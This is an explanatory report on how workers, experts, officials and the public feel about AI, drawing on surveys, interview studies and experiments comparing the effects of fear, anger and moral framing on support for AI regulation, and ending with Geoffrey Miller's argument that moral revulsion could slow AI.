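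In 2025, 64% of software developers saw no threat to their own jobs from AI, down from 68% a year earlier. By 2026 only 22% said they were happy at work, which Stack Overflow reports was a decline. Its question covered everything about the job, so the decline may have little to do with AI. However, *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) also reports growing distrust of how AI may affect developers' jobs.

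### What 1,250 workers told an AI interviewer

Anthropic's study is useful because three groups answered similar questions: 1,000 people in a general mix of occupations, 125 creative professionals (nearly half of them writers) and 125 scientists. Claude interviewed each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, following a plan that human researchers had reviewed. Participants also filled in a survey. Anthropic then used AI to find common themes in the transcripts, and rated how strongly people expressed emotions such as satisfaction, frustration and worry.

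In the general group, 65% were satisfied with the role of AI in their work and 55% expressed anxiety about its impact on their future, so at least 20% were both satisfied and anxious (65 + 55 − 100). Most of the anxious people were doing something about it. Some kept certain tasks for themselves, others took on more specialised work, and an interpreter who expected AI to replace most of the profession was preparing to retrain for a different trade. Only 8% of the whole group were anxious and had no clear plan.

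Feelings varied more among creative professionals. Visual artists and game developers were highly satisfied with AI but also unusually worried. Designers were mostly frustrated and not very satisfied. Of the creative professionals, 97% said AI saved them time, and one web writer had gone from 2,000 polished words a day to more than 5,000. But a voice actor said that some kinds of voice work had "essentially died", and another artist worried about having to sell AI-generated work to make a living.

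Scientists were less worried than creative professionals and generally didn't fear losing their jobs. Their main complaint was that they couldn't rely on AI. One mathematician said checking its answers took as long as doing the work. Even so, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, and many hoped for a system that could suggest new ideas. They felt secure partly because AI in 2025 couldn't do the central parts of their research, so they may feel less secure as it improves.

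These results probably make workers look happier with AI than they are. Anthropic sells AI to businesses and professionals, so it benefits if people believe workers like using it. It also designed the study, conducted the interviews with its own product and analysed the answers. It recruited participants from websites where people do small online tasks for pay, although all of them had another main job. People who strongly dislike AI are unlikely to sign up for a conversation with it, and those who do may be too polite to criticise it.

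*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rates how optimistic a sample of AI users were in 17,004 conversations with AI that touched on its effects on work. About 63% of the conversations were optimistic and 2% were pessimistic.

Anthropic acknowledges most of the weaknesses in its interviews, including that a text-only interviewer can miss emotion in someone's voice or face. It also published the transcripts so that others could check them. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) used an AI model to search them for five ways AI makes people's work harder to judge from outside, and two people independently coded 50 of the transcripts. They agreed with the model on 83% and 86% of judgements. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.66 and 0.70. AI therefore seems to read these interviews fairly reliably, but it may be worse at judging how worried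 somebody was than at noticing that they rewrote an AI-drafted email.

### Illustrators on Twitter

Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, studied what people wrote about AI without being asked. They collected about three million English-language posts from January 2019 to March 2023 that mentioned tools such as ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They then searched users' profiles for job titles and compared the 30 most common occupations.

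A language model estimated how likely each post was to be positive, neutral or negative. The post's score was the probability that it was positive minus the probability that it was negative. For example, a post with a 70% chance of being positive and a 10% chance of being negative would score 0.6. People in some occupations complain more about everything than people in others, so the researchers also scored a random sample of posts on any subject from each occupation.

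People in most occupations tweeted more positively about generative AI than they usually did. Lawyers stood out because their ordinary posts were relatively negative. Illustrators were by far the most negative about AI, and artists, writers and video streamers also had low sentiment scores. Illustrators and artists mainly objected to companies training AI on their work without permission, and one user accused the makers of a drawing program of supporting "art theft".

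The score can't distinguish fear from anger or disgust, but the complaint about theft suggests anger, because it blames someone for an injustice. Artists also feared being replaced by AI, according to *The Impact Of Generative AI On Artists* (2024), another study of social media posts. The study also found that members of the public were accusing artists of using AI, which caused stress and fear of unemployment. AI could therefore harm artists who neither used it nor lost commissions to it.

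In the Twitter study, illustrators' posts about AI in general became more positive just after they first mentioned a generative tool. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that illustrators admired the tools at first and turned against them when the copyright problem emerged. But only three of the 30 occupations showed a statistically significant jump like this, and one or two would be expected by chance.

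The study's age is a more serious problem. It ended four months after ChatGPT's release, when many people were still trying these tools for fun. At the time, every occupation was more positive than usual about AI for programming. In GDC's 2026 survey, however, 59% of game programmers thought generative AI was bad for their industry. The two studies covered different people and measured different things, but the other occupations may no longer feel as they did in early 2023. Illustrators' hostility does seem to have lasted, judging by the 64% of game artists in the GDC survey who thought generative AI was bad for their industry.

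### Teachers, health workers and manual workers

Studies that recruit people online or search social media reach writers and programmers more easily than nurses and bricklayers. People in education were the largest group in Anthropic's general sample (17%), but Anthropic gives no separate figures for them. It reports that emotions were remarkably similar across occupations in that sample, with high satisfaction and some frustration.

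The teachers quoted in these studies worry more about children than about their own jobs. A special education teacher told Anthropic that AI might help plan more varied activities for students. Another educator used AI but always wrote lesson plans without it. A teacher wrote in a Pew Research Center survey, discussed in an interview by podcast host Robert Wiblin, that AI was slowly taking over human traits such as curiosity and creativity, which adults needed to pass on to children. These examples do not show how common each view is among teachers.

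The evidence on doctors and nurses is even thinner. Some health workers in Anthropic's sample couldn't use AI because their employers didn't allow it, and they expected to automate many tasks once the rules changed.

Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll suggested that manual workers may be less worried about their jobs than office workers. Among the people Anthropic quotes, the closest to a transport worker is a trucking dispatcher, who was trying to focus on personal contact with customers but doubted the industry would need it in the long run.

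### AI experts, officials and the public

People who work on AI are far more optimistic about it than the general public. In research published in 2025, Pew Research Center compared about 1,000 AI experts with more than 5,000 American adults and found that 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) and Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, include further comparisons.

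| View | AI experts | US public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% | Stanford HAI |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | Stanford HAI |
| AI will have a positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% | Stanford HAI |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% | Stanford HAI |
| Highly concerned about AI causing job losses | 25% | 56% | Wiblin |

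The experts are calmer than the public even though they expect AI to spread further. Stanford HAI reports that experts forecast generative AI assisting with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public forecast 10%. Yam said that nearly 80% of experts believed Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of Americans said they did. The experts may be overestimating how common AI is, or people may not realise how often they use it.

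Experts may be optimistic because they understand AI better, because they earn a living from it, or because people who like AI are more likely to choose the field. The gap between experts and the public predates ChatGPT. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 computer science master's students in 2021. The students, who had just taken a course on AI, were more supportive than the public of using it, but not of regulating it. Knowledge alone is a weak explanation, because game programmers presumably know more about AI than most people, and most of them think it is harming their industry.

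Some experts also worry about AI. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. They found that 46% of the researchers and 59% of the public agreed that such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without these experiences. The gap was wider on whether developers should never build such systems, which 17% of researchers and 41% of the public believed. The questions were about a hypothetical kind of AI, so the answers don't show how dangerous either group considers today's systems.

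Local politicians' views are closer to the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who expected positive effects fell from 37% to 22%. Across both years, 48% thought AI would reduce jobs in their community and 63% thought it would worsen mental health. These answers are judgements about risk rather than reports of fear. 52% of the officials didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

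### Exposure to replacement

Miyazaki and colleagues found that occupations AI could affect more were not more hostile to it, although they should be if people dislike AI because it might replace them. The comparison used published scores of how much AI could affect each job, which were available for only 16 of the study's 30 occupations. On a score derived from a survey about AI and job tasks, the more exposed occupations were more positive about AI, with a correlation of 0.71. This result depended heavily on illustrators, and without them the correlation fell to 0.47, which could be due to chance. Another score, based on how closely job descriptions resembled patents, had a weak positive correlation with sentiment (0.26), which could also be due to chance.

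These scores treat a job as exposed whether AI helps the worker or takes the work away. A lawyer who can draft contracts faster and an illustrator whose clients stop calling would both count as exposed. AI can also help one worker and take work from another on the same project. A creative director told Anthropic that "my gain is another creative's loss", because the director no longer had to pay a product photographer $2,000 a day.

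AI could also reduce people's pay without putting them out of work. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by the investment firm Apollo Global Management on 321 American occupations. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points slower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, but there was no detectable loss of jobs. The effect was largest for the lowest-paid quarter, and there was no clear effect for the highest-paid quarter. This might help explain why executives like AI more than their staff do. Lichtenberg suggests that workers also resist AI because their relative pay is falling, but the motives workers gave in the surveys he cites were about losing their jobs.

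One of those surveys, from April 2026, covered 2,400 office and professional workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives. Among employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44% of those in Generation Z. Only 30% of those who admitted it, or about 9% of all employees surveyed, said their main reason was fear that AI would take their job.

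The survey's definition of sabotage was also very broad. It included plainly hostile acts, such as refusing to use the company's AI and deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad, but also using unauthorised AI tools and entering company information into public ones. An employee who pastes a spreadsheet into a personal chatbot because the official one is slow may be breaking the rules out of enthusiasm for AI. Writer, which commissioned the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence, sells AI systems to companies, and evidence that staff use unapproved tools could help it sell approved ones. The 29% is therefore a poor estimate of how many workers are trying to stop AI.

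Fear of replacement was more common in a June 2026 Software Finder survey of 1,005 American workers, also reported by Lichtenberg. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable. Thirteen percent had done a task by hand while pretending to use AI.

### Threats to professional identity

AI can threaten people's *professional identity*, their sense of who they are through the work they do, even when it doesn't threaten their income. Suppose a publisher guarantees a translator's salary for life but asks her to correct AI translations instead of writing her own. She has no reason to fear unemployment, so if she is still miserable, it is probably because she has lost the part of the work that made her feel like a translator.

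Replacement wasn't the main issue for interviewers in *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), who used an AI assistant that made suggestions during live interviews. Some worried that it would end up "dictating" the conversation, and one insisted, "I want to be the interviewer." Another wondered whether an interview that relied heavily on AI would still be "my work". Some also had complaints that weren't about identity, such as finding interviews less fun with the assistant or feeling more creative without it.

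If identity affects how workers feel about AI, they should want to keep the tasks they find meaningful and be glad to hand over the rest. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate how pointless tasks in their own occupations felt, using statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change", and how much they wanted AI to take them over. When a task's pointlessness rating was one standard deviation higher, the desire for AI to do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. One nurse found assessing patients with diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording their vital signs.

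That fits the idea of identity threat, but people would also want to get rid of pointless tasks because they are boring. The workers also thought AI needed less human help with those tasks, so some may have been choosing tasks they trusted AI to do. The clearest sign that identity matters in Anthropic's interviews is that all 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, even though many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist estimated that 60% came from AI and 40% from their own ideas.

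Wanting to seem in control may also affect what people tell researchers, since workers who are proud of their skills have a reason to describe AI as an assistant. In the general workforce, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. When Anthropic looked at how people actually used Claude, the split was nearly even, at 47% and 49%. The gap could have other causes, because the two sets of people were different and users may edit Claude's work after the conversation ends.

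Workers who use AI also have a reason to hide it. In Anthropic's interviews, 69% of the general workforce mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker who used AI "just said nothing" when a colleague said they hated it. A workplace can therefore seem more hostile to AI than it is, because AI users keep quiet when their colleagues criticize it.

### Authorship and honesty

Some workers object to AI because they think it would make their work dishonest or no longer theirs. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. Some reasons were practical, such as errors or a lack of local knowledge. Others concerned what people *should* do, and for these reasons interviewees would often give AI one task but not a very similar one.

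| Person | Would use AI for | Would not use AI for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanne, academic | Finding key points for a lecture | Writing the whole lecture | It wouldn't be her contribution |
| Jason, academic | Learning to use software | Writing | Sending it to others wouldn't feel honest |
| Isaac, marketing | Infographics and graphic art | Pictures of products for sale | Buyers need to be able to trust the seller |
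| Bella, marketing | Extending an existing promotional image | Making a whole show poster | It would take away the integrity of art |

Fear of losing work can't easily explain which uses of AI these people object to. AI that can make a good infographic threatens a marketer's job about as much as AI that can make a product photo. But a customer who buys a coat because of an invented photo has been misled, whereas nobody expects an infographic to be a photograph. Using real pictures of the coat would resolve Isaac's objection, but Leanne's would remain even if her students knew that AI had written the lecture.

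Downes and colleagues present these as examples and don't count how many people gave each reason, so they can't show that honesty matters more than job security. People worried about their jobs may also prefer to give a principled reason. Still, recipients of AI-written work, whose own jobs aren't at stake, sometimes have the same objection. A salesperson told Anthropic that colleagues could recognise AI-generated emails and felt slighted that the sender was "too lazy" to write to them personally.

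Beliefs about authorship may also contribute to the gap between experts and the public. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to write complex books or work as a therapist, but most AI researchers didn't. People who believe a good novel must come from a mind with feelings will probably see an AI-written one as a kind of fake, while a researcher may see only the output of a capable program.

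Illustrators have reason to be hostile to AI because it can do some of their paid work, it can take over the part that makes them artists, and many believe companies built it by stealing from them. Companies also trained AI on code that programmers had published, yet in the Twitter study every occupation was more positive than usual about AI for programming. Programmers may have seen training on their work as normal because they often share code for others to reuse, whereas illustrators expect to control copies of their pictures and so may have seen it as theft.

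## What each emotion does to policy support and behaviour

A truck driver who dreads self-driving trucks and an illustrator who thinks AI companies stole from artists may both tell a pollster that they want AI regulated. Their different emotions matter if frightened and angry people want different policies, or if only one group acts on its views.

### Frightening and hopeful messages

An experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford tested how 1,200 Americans responded to warnings that AI could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. The researcher randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it, and a control group read none of them. The fearful article described only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce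 them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What seemed to drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of extinction | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one | Feeling afraid, partly offset because readers found the fearful article less credible |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it, and the hopeful one had the highest average | Feeling afraid, and believing that regulation would work |
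| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article had the strongest effect | Feeling afraid raised support, and feeling hopeful lowered it |
| Plans to read or talk about the risks | The fearful and hopeful articles raised them slightly | Strong feelings of either kind |

The fearful article raised the share of people who called the risk of extinction "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, or from about 6 people to 27 if the groups were equal in size. It also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's level.

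Support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the lead over the other two articles was small enough to be chance, and readers' feelings of hope didn't explain it. The result therefore doesn't show that hope makes people want regulation. Readers did find the hopeful article more credible and were more likely to think regulation would be effective. People may want a remedy most when they feel threatened and also believe it will work.

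The articles also differed in content as well as tone. The hopeful one told readers what people were doing about the risks, while the fearful one did not. With only one article for each tone, a single persuasive example could also have affected the results. The researcher tried to deal with this by asking readers how they felt, but those feelings weren't randomly assigned. A person who already distrusted AI might both feel more afraid while reading and be more likely to support a pause. The researcher also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes chance findings more likely.

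Changing people's survey answers is easier than getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that direct warnings about extinction won't build the civil society movement needed to win strong AI policies. The Oxford results are compatible with that, since even intentions to read or talk about the risks rose only slightly, and people don't act on all their intentions.

### Anger compared with fear

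None of the Oxford articles was meant to make people angry. *Emotions and Policy Views*, a draft paper by Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025), compared fear and anger directly, but in an experiment about climate change. In late 2024, the researchers showed different videos to more than 5,000 Americans. The frightening video showed desperate people trapped in California wildfires. The anger video also showed the fires, but added that an electricity company had started one by failing to replace old hooks on its power lines, and that the government had favoured corporations instead of holding them to account.

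The anger video made people more likely to think humans cause climate change, more supportive of policies such as a carbon tax, and more willing to eat less meat and fly less. The frightening video had no detectable effect on any of these. Algan and colleagues compare the effects with the average difference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters. The anger video's effect was 12% of that gap for climate policies and 24% for personal action.

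These results fit the theory that anger makes people want to confront someone. However, the anger video also gave viewers a reason to want stricter rules, and even a calm viewer could have concluded from it that electricity companies need more supervision. The emotions also overlapped, as the frightening video made viewers angrier and more disgusted as well as more afraid. Their opinions stayed the same, so some disgust at a situation is evidently not enough to change views on policy, at least for climate change.

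A separate experiment by the same team, with over 3,500 Americans just before the 2024 election, is better evidence that feelings themselves can change opinion. Some participants watched wildfire videos that blamed corruption and corporate greed, and answered questions about what made them angry. They became more supportive of trade barriers, immigration restrictions and wealth redistribution. The increases were 11% to 15% of the gap between the two candidates' voters. Wildfires have no bearing on the merits of tariffs, so anger probably had some effect of its own. But the questions also reminded people of particular grievances, including trade with China.

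Anger moved people to the right on immigration and to the left on redistribution, so its political effect presumably depends on who they blame. Someone angry at AI companies may want to restrict them, while someone angry at foreign competitors may want American companies to build AI faster.

Anger also seems to spread further online than fear or disgust. In Algan and colleagues' analysis of tweets about climate change, angry tweets got about 50% more retweets than unemotional ones, and fearful tweets about 19% more. Disgusted tweets had no detectable advantage. If posts about AI follow the same pattern, social media will make the public look angrier and less frightened than it is.

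Researchers could test whether anger affects views of AI in the same way by telling three groups about a hospital AI system that missed a diagnosis. The first group would read only about the patient's ordeal. The second would also read a neutral account of how the company had ignored warnings from its own engineers, and the third would read an indignant account of the same facts. If the third group was clearly angrier than the second but wanted the same rules, the facts about the company would matter more than the anger.

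### Perceived risk, trust and support for regulation

Surveys offer more evidence about AI itself, although most measure how risky people think it is, not how afraid they are. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction and said whether it might harm them, other Americans or future generations. They also gave their views on slowing AI down and on banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

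The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when an attitude is one standard deviation higher. The model controls for the other attitudes and for traits such as age and political orientation.

| Attitude | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No detectable link |
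| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for bans. A person who scored 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale would be about one point higher in support for bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 20% to 46%.

These correlations can't show that seeing AI as risky makes people want to ban it. Someone who finds AI morally repellent may agree both that it is dangerous and that governments should ban it, without the first belief causing the second. Opponents of GM food who said they would ban it however small the risks still wrote mostly about risk. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causes, and they didn't measure disgust or moral conviction, either of which might account for part of the link.

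Perceived risk also predicts support for regulation outside the United States. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People chose between pairs of invented proposals, with randomly varied features, for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. They chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time, compared with roughly 44% for those that put innovation first.

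The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. It was therefore weaker among people who thought AI wouldn't affect them, as one would expect if indifference reduces the demand for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals but couldn't do the same with people's beliefs about AI, so they can't show that those beliefs cause the preference.

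The evidence on trust is less consistent. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either government or technology companies. The results may differ partly because Bullock and colleagues' measure of trust in government included whether governments had the power to regulate AI. When they used only a question about trust itself, the links between trust and support for slowing AI down and for bans both fell to 0.08. Believing that regulation can work may matter more than trusting the government in general, which would also help explain the response to the hopeful article in the Oxford experiment.

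*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political leanings and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which answers help to predict which others. The direction of an arrow isn't good evidence of cause, because the researchers ruled out some directions in advance. For example, their model allowed political leanings to affect views of AI but not the reverse.

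### Moral messages and compromise

Campaigners can present a technology as wrong as well as dangerous. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) compared moral and practical arguments against surveillance technology in a sample of 2,151 Americans, and against hiring algorithms in two further samples of 1,590 and 1,015. The moral arguments were that the technology harmed people, treated them unfairly or took away their freedom. The practical ones were that it was expensive and inefficient. A control group read a neutral description.

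The table gives the effects compared with the neutral description as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Moral messages | Practical messages |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the technology | −0.42 to −0.78 | −0.43 to −0.67 |
| Seeing one's view of it as a moral matter | +0.16 to +0.55 | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| Willingness to compromise in a game for money | −0.16 | No detectable effect |

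Both kinds of message reduced support by similar amounts, but they had opposite effects on how much people's opposition rested on moral conviction. The practical messages had their weakest effect on moral conviction in the surveillance experiment, and that effect could have been due to chance.

In the last experiment's game, participants chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of a hiring algorithm to none, knowing that their partner held the opposite view. They reached a deal only if both chose the same policy, and a policy closer to the partner's position gave the partner more of the money. The moral message made people concede slightly less. About 56% of the control group conceded more than the average person who read it. Those who read it also gave more support to an imaginary mayoral candidate who shared their view and refused to negotiate.

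The moral messages made people angrier and more disgusted than the neutral description did, while the practical messages did neither. In both experiments on hiring algorithms, people who felt more disgust also had stronger moral convictions about the technology. Anger was linked to moral conviction in only one of the experiments, and fear in neither. This is some of the best evidence that disgust plays a role in opposition to AI that fear doesn't. But Kodapanakkal and colleagues found the pattern while exploring their data and hadn't predicted it. Disgust may also result from moral conviction, since a person who decides that an algorithm discriminates against applicants may then call it disgusting. Some people who call it disgusting may just mean that it makes them angry.

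A campaign that relies on moral messages could therefore win supporters who make its law harder to pass. Suppose a third of a city council wants to ban automated hiring, a third wants yearly audits and a third wants no new rules. The council will pass an audit law if those who want a ban can accept audits, but it will pass nothing if they vote against audits because they think any automated hiring is wrong. However, Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite research linking moral conviction to greater political activity. A few people who won't compromise but attend every meeting may achieve more than a large group who would compromise but stay at home.

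### Could moral revulsion slow AI down?

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a moral backlash could slow AI more than even very strict regulation would. Miller was writing about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive. The argument has four steps:

1. AI will put people out of work, produce sexual products that many people find revolting, and help criminals and terrorists commit violence.
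2. People will come to see AI as evil. Because moral disgust spreads by association, they will also shun the researchers, companies, investors and suppliers involved.
3. Researchers will leave the field, investors will sell their shares, and suppliers will refuse to work with AI companies.
4. Governments will find it easier to ban AGI research, and the public will help enforce the ban by reporting people who break it.

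Miller gives chemical weapons and human cloning as examples of technologies that the public condemned before governments banned them. Miller has a peaceful backlash in mind, because the movement would lose its moral authority if it used violence.

The second step requires disgust, or something that spreads the way disgust does. Fear might lead an investor to demand safety tests before putting money into an AI company, but it wouldn't give landlords a reason to turn away AI researchers, which Miller thinks some would do.

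That step is also the least certain, because revulsion may be confined to a few uses of AI. Americans found AI clearly repugnant in only a small minority of occupations, and the share who opposed it outright varied widely by use. If AI-made pornography caused an outcry, a company could stop producing it and carry on with everything else, and a law against it would barely slow research on AGI. Miller would presumably reply that disgust at the pornography would spread to the whole company. There is some support for this, since people who moralize one use of AI tend to moralize others. But that evidence is about uses of AI, and people may not extend the same judgement to the engineers, let alone to the bank that lends the company money.

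Revulsion may also fade as people get used to AI. Miller's own example, cannabis, shows how this could happen, since US laws against it weakened as the stigma did. People who have experienced a particular use of AI tend to find it more acceptable and less unnatural. But familiarity doesn't always make people more accepting. Games professionals have had plenty of contact with generative AI, and their opinion of it has quickly worsened.

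Even lasting revulsion might not unite people politically. *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, Miller's post about an earlier Twitter poll, discusses how opposition to AI could become partisan, suggesting that left-wing populists might oppose AI because of unemployment and inequality, and religious conservatives because of "moral disgust at simulated souls". The two groups could join forces to stop a project, but they would find it harder to agree on a law, because higher taxes on AI companies might satisfy the populists but would do nothing about simulated souls. If moral conviction makes both groups less willing to compromise, that disagreement will be harder to settle.

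### What people did in 2026

The success of data-centre opponents in local ballots in November 2026 shows that opposition to AI can have practical effects. But the voters' motives only partly match Miller's account. Miller expected suppliers to turn AI companies away to avoid being tainted by them, whereas many of these voters were worried about electricity bills and water. The complaint in focus groups that data centres are "soulless" sounds closer to revulsion, but few voters named AI as their most important issue. The measures were also on the ballot only because companies were still trying to build so many data centres, so investors and suppliers hadn't abandoned those companies.

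In a September Quinnipiac poll, the Americans who said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems wanted a pause until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. A person who thought AI was evil would have little reason to want a safety evaluation.

Consumers mostly didn't avoid AI. The number of Americans using it rose in the year to March 2026, even as more came to expect harm from it. People with strong moral objections did use AI less in the grading experiment, but there seem to be too few of them to reduce overall use. Others may disapprove of AI but use it anyway because it saves time or their employer expects it.

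Using AI already carries some stigma at work, but judging by Anthropic's interviews, it makes people hide their use more than it makes them stop. Customers who hide their use bring an AI company as much revenue as those who recommend its product to colleagues.

Miller's prediction covers the years to 2043, so it could still come true. Evidence about the people Miller expects to leave the field would test it better than ballot measures and polls. If moral stigma were starting to slow AI down, talented graduates would be turning down well-paid jobs at AI companies because they would be ashamed to tell friends and family where they worked.
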